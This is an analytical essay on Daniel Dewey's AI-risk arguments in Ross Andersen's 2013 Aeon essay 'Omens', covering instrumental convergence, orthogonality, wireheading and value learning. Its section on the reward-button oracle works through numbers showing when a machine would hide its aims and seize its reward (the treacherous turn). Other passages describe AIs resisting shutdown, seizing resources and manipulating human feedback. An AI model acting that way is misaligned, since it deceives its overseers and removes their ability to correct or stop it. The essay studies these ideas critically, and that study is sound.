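# Daniel Dewey on AI Risk in Ross Andersen's Aeon Essay "Omens" (2013)

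## The essay, the institute and Daniel Dewey's part in it

*Omens*, a long essay by the journalist Ross Andersen about human extinction, appeared in the online magazine Aeon on 25 February 2013. Andersen had spent a week in Oxford the previous December with the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group at the university that studied humanity's long-run prospects. About a third of the essay concerns artificial intelligence, and the main speaker in that part is Daniel Dewey, then a research fellow at the institute. Dewey told Andersen that a machine much more intelligent than people would leave no room for human existence if it pursued almost any goal to the full. The machine would need matter for its projects and, without any malice, might give the people in its way no more thought than a builder gives an ant colony. It might also behave very well until it was strong enough that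 it no longer had to.

Andersen covers several other subjects before and after this argument. He opens in Oxford's natural history museum, in front of a Megalosaurus, a dinosaur whose thigh bone a professor in 1676 mistook for a giant's. He then discusses natural dangers such as exploding stars, asteroids and supervolcanoes, none of which much worries Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute. Human technology worries Bostrom more, because humanity has no track record of surviving it. Andersen thinks a nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, and he spends longer on engineered microbes, which small groups may one day be able to make. After discussing artificial intelligence, he asks why astronomers see no trace of intelligent life elsewhere, as they should if it tends to spread between the stars. Robin Hanson, a research associate of the institute, calls whatever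 stops such life the "great filter". Bostrom hopes that the Mars rover Curiosity finds no sign of life, since life that had arisen twice in one solar system would suggest that the filter still lies ahead of humanity. Near the end Andersen visits Toby Ord, a philosopher who founded a charity for the world's poor and is trying to work out whether the trillions of people who might live later have a stronger claim than the poor do today.

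### Terms the argument needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of something that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2002 paper. Because the damage must be permanent, most events that newspapers call catastrophes do not qualify. Bostrom tells Andersen that even a collapse of civilisation that took 100,000 years to repair would be a brief pause on cosmic time scales.

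A superintelligence is a machine far better than people at nearly all kinds of thinking. A pocket calculator is better than any accountant at long division but useless for the rest of an accountant's job. A superintelligence would do the whole job better, and a doctor's or lawyer's job too.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. If someone crosses the country to see a newborn niece, the visit is a final goal and getting a train ticket is an instrumental one, since the ticket would be useless to them without the visit. Andersen uses neither term, but Dewey's examples depend on the difference. His imagined machine tears up the Earth to make solar panels only to get power for some other goal, and it harms people in the process.

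### The institute in December 2012

The institute began in 2005 as a three-year project funded by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) puts his gift to Oxford at more than £70 million. Bostrom's share was enough for a few people. In the early years they worked largely on the ethics of using drugs and other technologies to enhance human minds and bodies, and the European Union paid for one of the first big projects. Anders Sandberg joined in January 2006 and stayed to the end. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that the enhancement work wound down in about 2010 and the safety of artificial intelligence became a major focus.

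Bostrom set out to write a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the others and became a book of its own, *Superintelligence*, a bestseller of 2014. Bostrom told Andersen the same story, but Andersen's dates differ from Sandberg's. Andersen writes that Bostrom assembled the first notes in early 2012. Sandberg says the book was under way in 2009 and an early manuscript was circulating at a conference in January 2011. Sandberg worked at the institute, and a manuscript at a conference is hard to misremember by a year, so the essay is probably wrong. If so, the ideas Andersen encountered were older than he implies, and people at the institute had been arguing about them for some time.

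He arrived in a busy month. In December 2012 Oxford hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence, which Andersen defines as a computational system that can achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. The Future of Humanity Institute followed it with a conference on how such systems might affect the world. The institute had by then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. Its website still lists two papers from 2012 among its key papers, one by Bostrom on the motivations of superintelligent machines and one by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control a machine that only answers questions. Both subjects appear in Andersen's essay.

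The institute later grew to about 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement it blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty, but Sandberg concedes that he and his colleagues had put too little work into university politics.

### Dewey before Oxford

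Dewey studied at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Andersen says his subjects were robotics and computer science, while the biography published with his TEDxVienna talk lists computer science and philosophy. He also did research at Intel's Pittsburgh laboratory. While working as a software engineer at Google, he read the academic literature on artificial intelligence at night. After a year in Google's home town, he noticed that careers at the company tend to be short and that he might soon lose his chance to make a risky change. He wrote a paper on how to select the motivations of intelligent agents and sent it unsolicited to Bostrom. A year later the institute hired him. His fellowship was part of its programme on the impacts of future technology, for which Martin's school at Oxford provided £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014.

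Andersen does not name the paper. The most likely candidate is Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which appeared in the proceedings of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence and proposes a machine that learns what people value instead of pursuing a reward. The dates fit well enough, since Tyler (2011) had posted a link to a draft in an online discussion group by 25 April 2011, about a year before Dewey moved to Oxford. This is an inference from subject and timing, and Dewey may have sent Bostrom something else.

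The paper bears the name of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a Californian research organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2013. Dewey was a research associate there while he held the Oxford fellowship. In the paper's abstract, he already argues that machines built on reinforcement learning (designing or training an agent to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible) will often work at cross-purposes to people. His eight references include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known thinker, and Steve Omohundro, who had written about the drives that most advanced machines would share. Bostrom appears only as an editor of the volume containing Yudkowsky's chapter. He had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and Dewey may well have learned from him in other ways. But Dewey had published the core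 of what he told Andersen before he worked for Bostrom, so it would be a mistake to treat him as Bostrom's spokesman.

### Who says what

In the passage on artificial intelligence, Andersen often switches between speakers and puts vivid prose of his own between their quotations. The table follows the essay's order.

| Matter in *Omens* | Whose words |
|---|---|
| Human brains suit life on the savannah and do badly at probability | Dewey, quoted |
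| The brain's cap on working memory, and what a mind with 90 thoughts at once might do | Andersen, working from a list that Dewey gave him |
| The tiny gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans, and its huge effects | Armstrong, quoted |
| The warning not to picture a cleverer version of oneself; empathy as an extra that evolution installed | Andersen |
| An AI as a force of nature, like a star system or a hurricane | Bostrom, in Andersen's paraphrase |
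| Most goals, fully realised, as incompatible with human existence; the solar panels; the ant colonies | Dewey, quoted |
| The machine that drugs people with heroin to make them happy, or locks them up | Andersen |
| The question-answering machine with a reward button | Dewey, quoted; Andersen credits Bostrom with the name "Oracle" |
| The sealed vault in Alaska, with "yes" and "no" as the only outputs | Andersen |
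| The enemy in a cage; the machine that leaves messages for its future selves | Dewey, quoted |
| The guess that general AI could be ten great insights away | Andersen |

Very little of this passage comes from Bostrom. Andersen does not quote him once between sitting down to tea with Dewey and the end of the passage, and Bostrom contributes only a paraphrased comparison and a name. Yet the essay opens and closes with him among the dinosaur bones, and his name became attached to all of it. Two days after publication the space blog Centauri Dreams, in *Bostrom* (2013), recommended the essay as a feature on Bostrom's ideas. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk* website filed it as an interview with him, perhaps by habit, since the same page lists an interview that Andersen had done with Bostrom for The Atlantic in March 2012. A separate notice from the institute correctly calls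 the essay Andersen's account of a visit. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* quoted only Andersen's words but credited "these thinkers" as a group with the view that AI is deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war. Dewey had declined to give such a ranking when Andersen asked him for one.

This matters, even though everyone concerned was on roughly the same side, because the three voices describe different machines. Andersen's machine has human happiness as its final goal but misunderstands what happiness is, so it gives people heroin. Dewey's machine builds solar panels, a goal that doesn't involve people, and harms them in the process. An objection to one example may not apply to the other. A reader might reply, for instance, that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody who asks for happiness means heroin. That is a fair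 point against Andersen's example, though it leaves open whether the machine would care. It doesn't apply to Dewey's, because his machine hasn't misunderstood what anyone meant.

Bostrom's comparison to a hurricane, "strong, but indifferent" as Andersen reports it, fits Dewey's ants better than his machine with the reward button. A hurricane has no goal and doesn't hide its strength until people lower their guard, while the machine does something very similar to that. Dewey also calls the caged machine "your enemy", which seems to contradict indifference, but he probably meant that its goals conflict with ours, not that it hates us. Readers who think the whole passage comes from one person will find it muddled here, mostly because of the editing.

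Andersen had some basis for what he wrote in his own voice. He had spent a week with people whose job was to discuss these things, and his list of precautions for the Alaskan vault covers the same ground as a paper Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had just published on controlling question-answering machines. Dewey may have told him some of it over tea. But Andersen didn't attribute the vault or the heroin example to anyone, so neither is evidence of what Dewey believed. Andersen also selected the quotations from a longer conversation, which is a reason to read them alongside Dewey's own writing.

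## Why a superhuman machine need not spare people

Dewey's case in *Omens* rests on one sentence: "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence." He called this the basic problem and gave Andersen a few examples, but he didn't lay out the steps. They are roughly these:

1. Human intelligence is not the upper limit, so a machine could be far more capable than people.
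2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. Most goals, pursued without limit, call for matter and energy that people depend on.
4. Nothing in such a goal makes the machine stop for people's sake.

"Strong realisation" presumably means achieving a goal as completely as physics allows. A chess program that wins its games has achieved its goal in the ordinary sense, while one that turns a continent into computers so that it never loses again has realised the same goal strongly. The meaning of "most" is less clear. Dewey seems to be counting every goal a machine could in principle pursue, and very few of those involve people. The goals that engineers are likely to choose, or that training is likely to produce, are a much smaller set, and much of the disagreement about his argument is about which set to count.

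### Whether people are near the limit

Andersen began by asking how anyone knows that the human brain isn't as good as intelligence gets. Dewey answered that people are terrible at anything involving probability, and that they took thousands of years to notice natural selection. In his view, the ancient Greeks had everything they needed to discover it, because they knew about heritability, limited resources, reproduction and death. He thought a machine built to draw inferences about the world could make such discoveries much faster.

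The example is a little unfair to the Greeks, because Darwin's readers also had fossils of extinct animals and good reasons to think the Earth was very old. The professor who thought the Megalosaurus bone was a giant's needed more fossils at least as much as he needed more intelligence. Still, missing evidence probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

Dewey also listed physical limits of the brain. In Andersen's retelling, an average person can hold about seven separate items in mind at once and a genius perhaps nine. Evolution produced that limit, but thought doesn't require it, and a machine might handle 90.

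In 2012 this was speculation, but by the autumn of 2026 it could be tested in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems. One was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he had expected to wait another 10 to 20 years for it.

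On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had wanted since the late 1970s. The result concerns two ways of computing a single number from a square grid of numbers. Each way of picking one entry from every row of an n × n grid, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with some of the products subtracted, and this change makes it possible to compute with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) of these operations, for some constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no fixed power is enough.

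These proofs support the first premise far better than anything Dewey could have cited when he spoke to Andersen. Machines now make some discoveries faster than the people who spent careers looking for them. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog *Computational Complexity* with Gasarch, argued in 2022 that AI was a long way from even checking and completing the informal proofs in one of his papers. In the blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself.

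It is less clear whether the machines think thoughts that people can't. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the unique games conjecture for years, said its proof relied on a "completely new bizarre code". But the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end in diagonalisation, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls the oldest trick in the book. The October release also had clear limits, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

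Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof but has no comparable way to check a new theory of biology or a plan to outwit a government. A system that beats every mathematician might still be bad at running a mine, and Dewey's machine needs practical abilities of that kind too. Armstrong's remark in the same essay that a small edge in intelligence gave humans a population of 7 billion and left chimpanzees endangered is meant to show that intelligence leads to practical power. But humans took a very long time to turn that edge into power, and did it by accumulating knowledge over many generations. The proofs are not evidence for the other three premises, and the systems that produced them were proving theorems that people wanted proved.

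### A clever machine with any goal

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the standard statement of the second premise. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or calculating digits of pi. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple machine couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

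Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine might not see that wiping out humanity is wrong. Even if there are moral facts, and fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine might lack the ability to grasp them and still plan superbly. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be excellent at getting what he wants. Many people's first response is that a truly intelligent being would see that wiping out humanity is wrong, and the AI researcher Mark Waser argued similarly in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

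Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out a further reason why thinking harder might not improve a machine's final goal. To learn that a goal is mistaken, the machine would have to judge it against some other standard. In that case the other standard was its final goal all along. (Petersen goes on to look for a way round this.)

This seems right, but it only shows that such machines are possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and likewise begins by showing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. Companies train today's models on enormous amounts of human writing and then reinforce the behaviour they want, rather than picking a goal at random from all the possible ones, so one would expect the results to lean towards human concerns.

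Bostrom allows for this objection in his paper. He says one could predict a superintelligence's goals from its designers' intentions, if the designers were competent enough, or from the human brain it was copied from, though he warns that copying could corrupt those goals. He also thought it would be easier to build a machine with the goal of calculating digits of pi than one with human-like values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, but much less obvious if the system learns from what people have written.

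The usual reply is that training only shapes what a system does in the situations it meets during training. Several different goals could produce the same good behaviour there but lead to different behaviour later, when the system is more powerful or the world has changed. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't support Dewey's "most". It implies only that a bad goal could get through training, and finding out how often that happens requires experiments rather than a count of possible goals.

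### Why the goal would need the Earth

Dewey used the solar panels as an example of the third premise. He said they could be a step towards giant computers or other large engineering works. The final goal of those works hardly matters, because most large projects need energy.

The idea predates Dewey. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applied the argument to a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and it will try to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its play. Omohundro says the robot would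 behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess, even though nobody programmed it to do any of this.

Four years later, in 2012, Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that some intermediate goals help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list of these goals is close to Omohundro's but adds better technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and pointed out that most adults file a tax return without having a drive to do it. The same paper cites Dewey's *Learning What to Value* as early work on how to give a machine goals that respect people.

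Bostrom also explains why a machine would keep acquiring resources however much it already had. It could always use more matter for faster computers, backups or stronger defences. Once it could build a space probe that copies itself, building the first one would be enough to gain it much of the universe. But Dewey's sentence leaves out Bostrom's conditions. The argument works best for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can easily turn raw matter into something useful. If resources are hard to get, or competitors already hold them, acquiring more may not be worth the effort.

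A shared drive to acquire resources is also not a threat by itself. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012) found that Bostrom defended two theses explicitly and relied on a third without stating it. Dewey goes from goals to resources to the end of humanity in a single sentence.

### Goals with a limit

Even a machine with a finite goal might keep gathering resources after reaching it. In a footnote, Bostrom considers a machine asked to make 32 paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made 32 good ones, so it might keep checking with better instruments and gathering resources for more checks. He adds that it would continue only while it could get the resources without giving up anything that mattered and had no better option.

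That condition weakens the reply considerably. The hundredth check adds almost nothing, so even a tiny penalty for using resources would end the process. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the extreme case, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. But someone has to include the penalty and design it correctly. A poorly designed penalty on electricity, for example, might lead the machine to do its work by some other wasteful means. Omohundro's phrase about counteracting the drives already allows for such a fix, and he never claimed it would be easy.

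Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, once suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth to build supercomputers for the job. In November 2026 an Anthropic model proved the hypothesis without taking over the Earth, so a machine can evidently reach an extremely hard goal without going to that extreme. This is only weak evidence against Minsky's suggestion, since nobody thinks the model could have taken over the Earth if it had tried. Dewey's claim covers only goals that a machine realises strongly, so a defender of his argument still has to explain why anyone would build a machine that pursues its goal that way, or how one might come about by accident.

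### What mathematicians can prove about "most"

Alexander Turner and colleagues made part of the third premise precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied simplified worlds made of states, with moves between them and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and then choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and the highest reward falls on "off" in six of them. In the other 18, the machine does better by staying on, whatever the sizes of the rewards. Turner and colleagues prove a far more general result. In worlds with the right symmetries, for any set of rewards, most ways of rearranging them among the states make it optimal to keep more options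 open.

The theorem gives "most" a definite meaning, which Dewey never did, but it does so by counting every possible assignment of rewards equally. A designer who wants the machine to accept being switched off will give "off" the highest reward, and the theorem doesn't show how often designers succeed. It also describes the best possible way of acting, which training may not find, and it doesn't directly cover people, matter or energy.

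The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks which choices a rational agent would then be more likely to make. The agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and give itself more choices later. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other items on the list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the result supports the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

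The two works agree about keeping options open, but Dewey's solar panel example also requires that seizing matter open more options than it closes. This is probably true of a machine that can seize matter easily and that nobody can stop. It is doubtful for a weaker machine, which might lose everything if caught. The formal work therefore lends some support to the third premise, but much of the case depends on the machine being superintelligent.

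### The ants

The ant comparison belongs to the fourth premise. The builder in it has nothing against ants, destroys only the nests on the site, and would leave those alone too if that were easier. A malicious builder would look for nests to destroy even if it delayed the work.

Whether a machine is hostile or indifferent may make little difference to the people in its way, but it does affect what one should expect from the machine. An indifferent machine has no grudge that better treatment could settle, and appeals to its conscience would be useless. It would also have no reason to cause suffering for its own sake, though films about robot uprisings usually suggest otherwise.

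Dewey's comparison with ants fails in two ways. Unlike ants facing a bulldozer, people might switch the machine off. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence could see humans as potential threats as well as raw material, so it might kill them deliberately without hating them. In this respect the comparison understates the danger. On the other hand, the comparison alone doesn't imply extinction, because builders destroy many nests but use only part of the land, leaving plenty for ants. The extinction in Dewey's argument comes from "strong realisation", in which a machine would use all the land.

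Even then, a machine that cared a little about people might spare them. If it could reach other stars, Earth would be a tiny fraction of what it could have, and it would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. The fourth premise therefore holds only if the machine cares hardly at all about people. A machine with a random goal would probably have no such concern. A model trained on human writing might well end up with some, although a machine that was only slightly fond of humans could also keep a few of them wherever suited it and use the rest of the planet.

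### Dewey's version of 2014

Fifteen months after the essay, Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, set out a "catastrophic accident pathway" on a slide. It has four steps:

1. A system has extremely powerful inference and planning.
2. Someone misuses it by accident.
3. It adopts convergent instrumental goals, such as improving itself, acquiring resources and preserving itself.
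4. These have global side effects, as its infrastructure spreads and it neutralises threats.

The last two steps repeat the points about the solar panels and the ants in drier language. The main change is in the second step, where an accident replaces the claim about most goals. According to the next slide, an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses. Suppose, for illustration, that each use of such a system carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. After a thousand independent uses, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%, even though almost every goal that people gave the system was harmless.

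This is a better argument than the one in the essay. It holds even if engineers avoid choosing goals at random, because they only have to slip once. But it assumes that the risk per use stays about the same, whereas people often learn from small accidents before a large one. Dewey seems to have had this in mind, since much of the talk is about how well informed people will be by then, how well they will coordinate and what they will know about safety.

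He also lists as research questions several things that the sentence in *Omens* took for granted. He calls for better models of how convergent instrumental goals arise, and asks whether people could mitigate or avoid them. Another question is whether such goals could be kept from having global effects, so that a machine might still seek more resources, but only within a limited area. By May 2014, he was asking whether engineers might be able to remove parts of the incompatibility between most goals and human existence, which he had called the basic problem in the essay.

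## The question-answering machine with a reward button

Dewey's longest example in *Omens* is a machine that has a dangerous goal but behaves well at first, so its owners have no reason to switch it off. It is an oracle AI, a system built only to answer questions, with a button on its side. Whenever it gets an engineering problem right, someone presses the button, and that press is its reward.

The machine's goal is to receive as many button presses as possible over the entire future. Its owners expect correct answers, and for a long time they get them. When they want a flying car, the machine designs one with safety features they hadn't thought of. It may help people live longer and travel into space. The owners use it more and more and tell it more about the world. Then they ask for a cure for a rare disease. They build the design it supplies, which turns out to be a tool that the machine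 controls and can use to make almost anything. The machine then converts much of the Earth into equipment that protects the button and presses it as fast as possible. It also lists threats to future presses, with people probably near the top and the eventual expansion of the Sun further down.

Rewarding the machine for right answers sounds sensible, and it works as long as people control the button. But the machine's goal is to have the button pressed, which can happen without a right answer. Andersen then asks whether people could confine such a machine, and Dewey doubts that they could reliably contain something far more intelligent than themselves.

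### What the machine maximises

In reinforcement learning, a system repeatedly acts, observes the result and receives a reward, and it looks for the way of acting that earns the most reward. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and learn for itself which moves lead to wins. This is useful because people can often recognise success without being able to explain how to achieve it. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes the hope behind the method, which is that if the system gets reward only when it does what people want, the actions that earn the most reward will be the ones people want.

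Dewey had already rejected this hope in 2011, in *Learning What to Value*, and the button story is largely a popular version of that paper. The paper examines an extremely intelligent agent that follows a single rule, adapted from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of general intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

a* = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) · (r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_m)

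Here e is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and a is an action it could take at the current step, k. Each h is a complete history that might result, ending at step m, and P(h | e, a) is the probability of that history given e and a. The r's are the rewards the agent would receive in that history from now on. Σ_h multiplies each history's total reward by its probability and adds up the products, argmax_a picks the action with the largest sum, and a* is that action. An action with an even chance of bringing 10 presses or none is worth 5, so the agent will prefer one that is certain to bring 6.

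The formula has no term for engineering problems or the people at the button. A history in which grateful owners press the button 90 times scores 90, and one in which the machine gets rid of its owners and presses it 1,000 times scores 1,000. Dewey concluded that reinforcement learning, used in the real world, can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, so he expected them to clash with people often.

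Dewey argues in a footnote that an agent that controls its own reward would still seek energy, space and safety. He is responding to the idea that the machine would stop bothering anyone once it had the button, much as a drug addict with an unlimited supply might never leave the house. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards, including future ones, and it needs energy, space and safety to keep them coming. In the essay, the machine prepares for asteroids for this reason.

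Another objection is that such an agent might never become powerful enough to matter. According to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites Dewey's paper, an agent that only maximises reward may not model itself, and so couldn't protect or improve its own hardware. This objection is reasonable for an agent defined by the formula alone, which treats the agent as outside the world it predicts. It is less convincing for a system that has read a lot about computers, since it could learn that a wrecked computer receives no more button presses.

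### Why it would behave well first

An invented example shows how the same goal can produce both good behaviour and the later takeover. Suppose the oracle will face 100 questions. If it answers them all honestly, it gets 90 right and earns 90 presses. If it tries to seize the button before the first question, it has a 1% chance of getting 1,000 presses in the time available. If it fails, its owners switch it off and it gets none. The attempt would therefore yield 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 presses on average, far fewer than 90, so the oracle answers the questions.

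After 50 questions, the machine has earned 45 presses. Its owners now trust it and have built some of its designs, so its chance p of successfully seizing the button may be much higher. Half the time is left, so success would bring 500 presses. If it tries now, its expected total is 45 + 500p presses, which is more than the 90 it would expect from answering questions to the end if p exceeds 9%.

The threshold is 9% at every stage, because each remaining question is worth 0.9 of a press if the oracle stays honest and 10 presses if it controls the button. But the oracle may do better by waiting after it passes the threshold. If its chance of success is 10% after 50 questions, an attempt then gives an expected total of 95 presses. If it expects its chance to reach 50% after 60 questions, waiting until then gives 54 + 200 = 254. Its owners would see the same behavior at 10% as they did at 1%.

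Whether the oracle should try to seize the button depends heavily on how many presses it could gain. If its goal counted at most one press per question, holding the button from the start would be worth only 100 presses, and the oracle would need a better than 90% chance of success to justify trying. If its goal covered only the current question, it would have no reason to build up trust for later. Dewey's machine has neither limit, because its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future.

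Bostrom later named this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he describes an AI that behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong enough. Its developers see that more intelligent versions have so far been safer, and they reasonably take this as evidence that the next version will be safe too. The evidence becomes misleading when the AI is strong enough to win. *Omens* came out more than a year before *Superintelligence*, but Bostrom was already writing the book when Andersen visited Oxford, so it's hard to say whether Dewey or Bostrom thought of the idea first.

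The argument also depends on the machine judging its chances well. An overconfident oracle that mistook a 1% chance for 20% would try to seize the button on the first day and almost certainly fail, which would warn its owners. A treacherous turn without warning requires that the machine and its less capable predecessors all judged their own power accurately, long before any of them was powerful. This is possible, but Dewey's story assumes it without argument.

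### Dewey's remedy

In the same 2011 paper, Dewey proposed an agent that doesn't treat a number arriving from outside as its goal. It uses a utility function, a rule that gives each possible history a number saying how good it is for the agent. The agent doesn't know which utility function is the right one, so it considers many candidates and learns about them from evidence. Dewey called it a value learner. Its rule is:

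a* = argmax_a Σ_h P(h | e, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The first part is the same as before. U is a candidate utility function, U(h) is the score it gives to a history, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the correct utility function, given everything that happens in that history. Each possible future therefore gets an average of the candidates' scores, weighted by how likely each candidate would look by the end of that future.

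*Value learners & wireheading* explains the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work. One candidate function values delivery to the home and the other values delivery to the office. To add some numbers, suppose that each is 50% likely to be right, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is lowers the score by 0.1. If the drone guesses, it can expect 0.5. If it finds out first, it will make the right delivery and score 0.9. It checks only because the rule evaluates each future using the information the drone would have by then. A drone that evaluated later deliveries using its present 50/50 values would give either destination 0.5, so it wouldn't accept any loss to learn which was right.

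A value learner could have a button too, but it would treat a press only as evidence that it had done well. If it understood that it was pressing the button itself, it would learn nothing from the presses, just as students who give themselves full marks learn nothing about their ability. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) develop a similar design, in which the agent uses reward to learn a utility function. Their design needs an extra constraint on the agent's actions to remove the incentive for wireheading, which means taking control of one's own reward signal.

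The hardest part of Dewey's formula is P(U | h), because someone has to specify what counts as evidence about the right utility function. Bostrom later adapted the design, and Petersen describes Bostrom's version as judging candidate functions against a fixed "value criterion". In one of Bostrom's examples, the criterion is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. A machine with that goal would try to work out what is probably written in the envelope, and would avoid harming people because those values probably rule it out. But the designers still have to write the criterion, and for human values as a whole that is nearly as hard as writing down the values. Bostrom also concedes that the full calculation is far too large to carry out.

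*Value learners & wireheading* describes a problem with one shortcut, which is to have a learner look only a fixed number of steps ahead. Such a learner may have an incentive to alter itself so that its later versions keep looking at the same stretch of the future, even though its designers want those versions to look further ahead.

A value learner may also try to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is unsure whether cake or death is good, and considers each 50% likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask a person which is right. It expects the answer to be cake. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, it will stay at 50% and cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

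A sensible learner that expected to hear "cake" would already believe that cake is good, but Armstrong's agent doesn't, because the answer changes its values only if someone gives it. His remedy requires that none of the agent's actions can change how likely it expects each utility function to look afterwards, even when it takes any particular fact as given. The agent could still learn, but it couldn't expect to push its values in a direction it chooses. The condition has to hold for particular facts because an agent might, for example, expect to hear that whichever option is harder is the good one. Cake and death would remain equally likely overall, but the agent would still prefer not to hear the answer.

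If a person's approval counts as evidence, a machine can change the evidence by persuading, bribing or threatening that person. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes testing a design by asking whether pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains would raise the machine's expected score. If it would, the design is flawed, even if the machine has no such button. By that test, many apparently sensible learners have the same fault as Dewey's oracle, except that their incentive would be to control a person.

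Everitt and Hutter found a version of this problem in their own design. As Petersen explains, an ordinary learner of the kind they designed has an incentive to steer the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter propose a fix but are unsure how generally it applies. Dewey's value learner is therefore better seen as a clear statement of what a safe machine would have to do than as a design engineers could have built in 2013.

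### Better rewards

In 2014 Dewey returned to systems that learn from reward. His *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* was a paper in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a symposium held by AAAI, a large association of AI researchers. The principle is that as these systems become more general and independent, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes more important and more difficult.

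For example, if a cleaning robot can only move around and suck up dirt, rewarding it for the dirt it collects works well enough. A more capable robot could empty its bag on the carpet and collect the same dirt again. People could reward it for a clean floor instead, but then it might stop them from walking on the floor. Each new ability gives the robot more ways to earn the reward, and the designers have to anticipate all of them.

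Judging the finished work doesn't always help, because the judge may not know how the system produced it. The system needs only one picture to copy from, but someone who rewards original pictures may have to compare a drawing with every existing picture to be sure it isn't a copy.

This claim is more practical than the one in the button story, and it doesn't require a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read list of research problems, cites both of Dewey's papers. The more recent *Reward Function Design* still asks which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. It suggests human social instincts as evidence that such functions exist.

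### Whether a system trained on reward wants reward

Dewey's formula describes an agent that predicts its future rewards and chooses actions to increase them. Most systems called reinforcement learners don't obviously do this. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, strengthening whatever led to a high score. Once the network is in use, there may be no reward.

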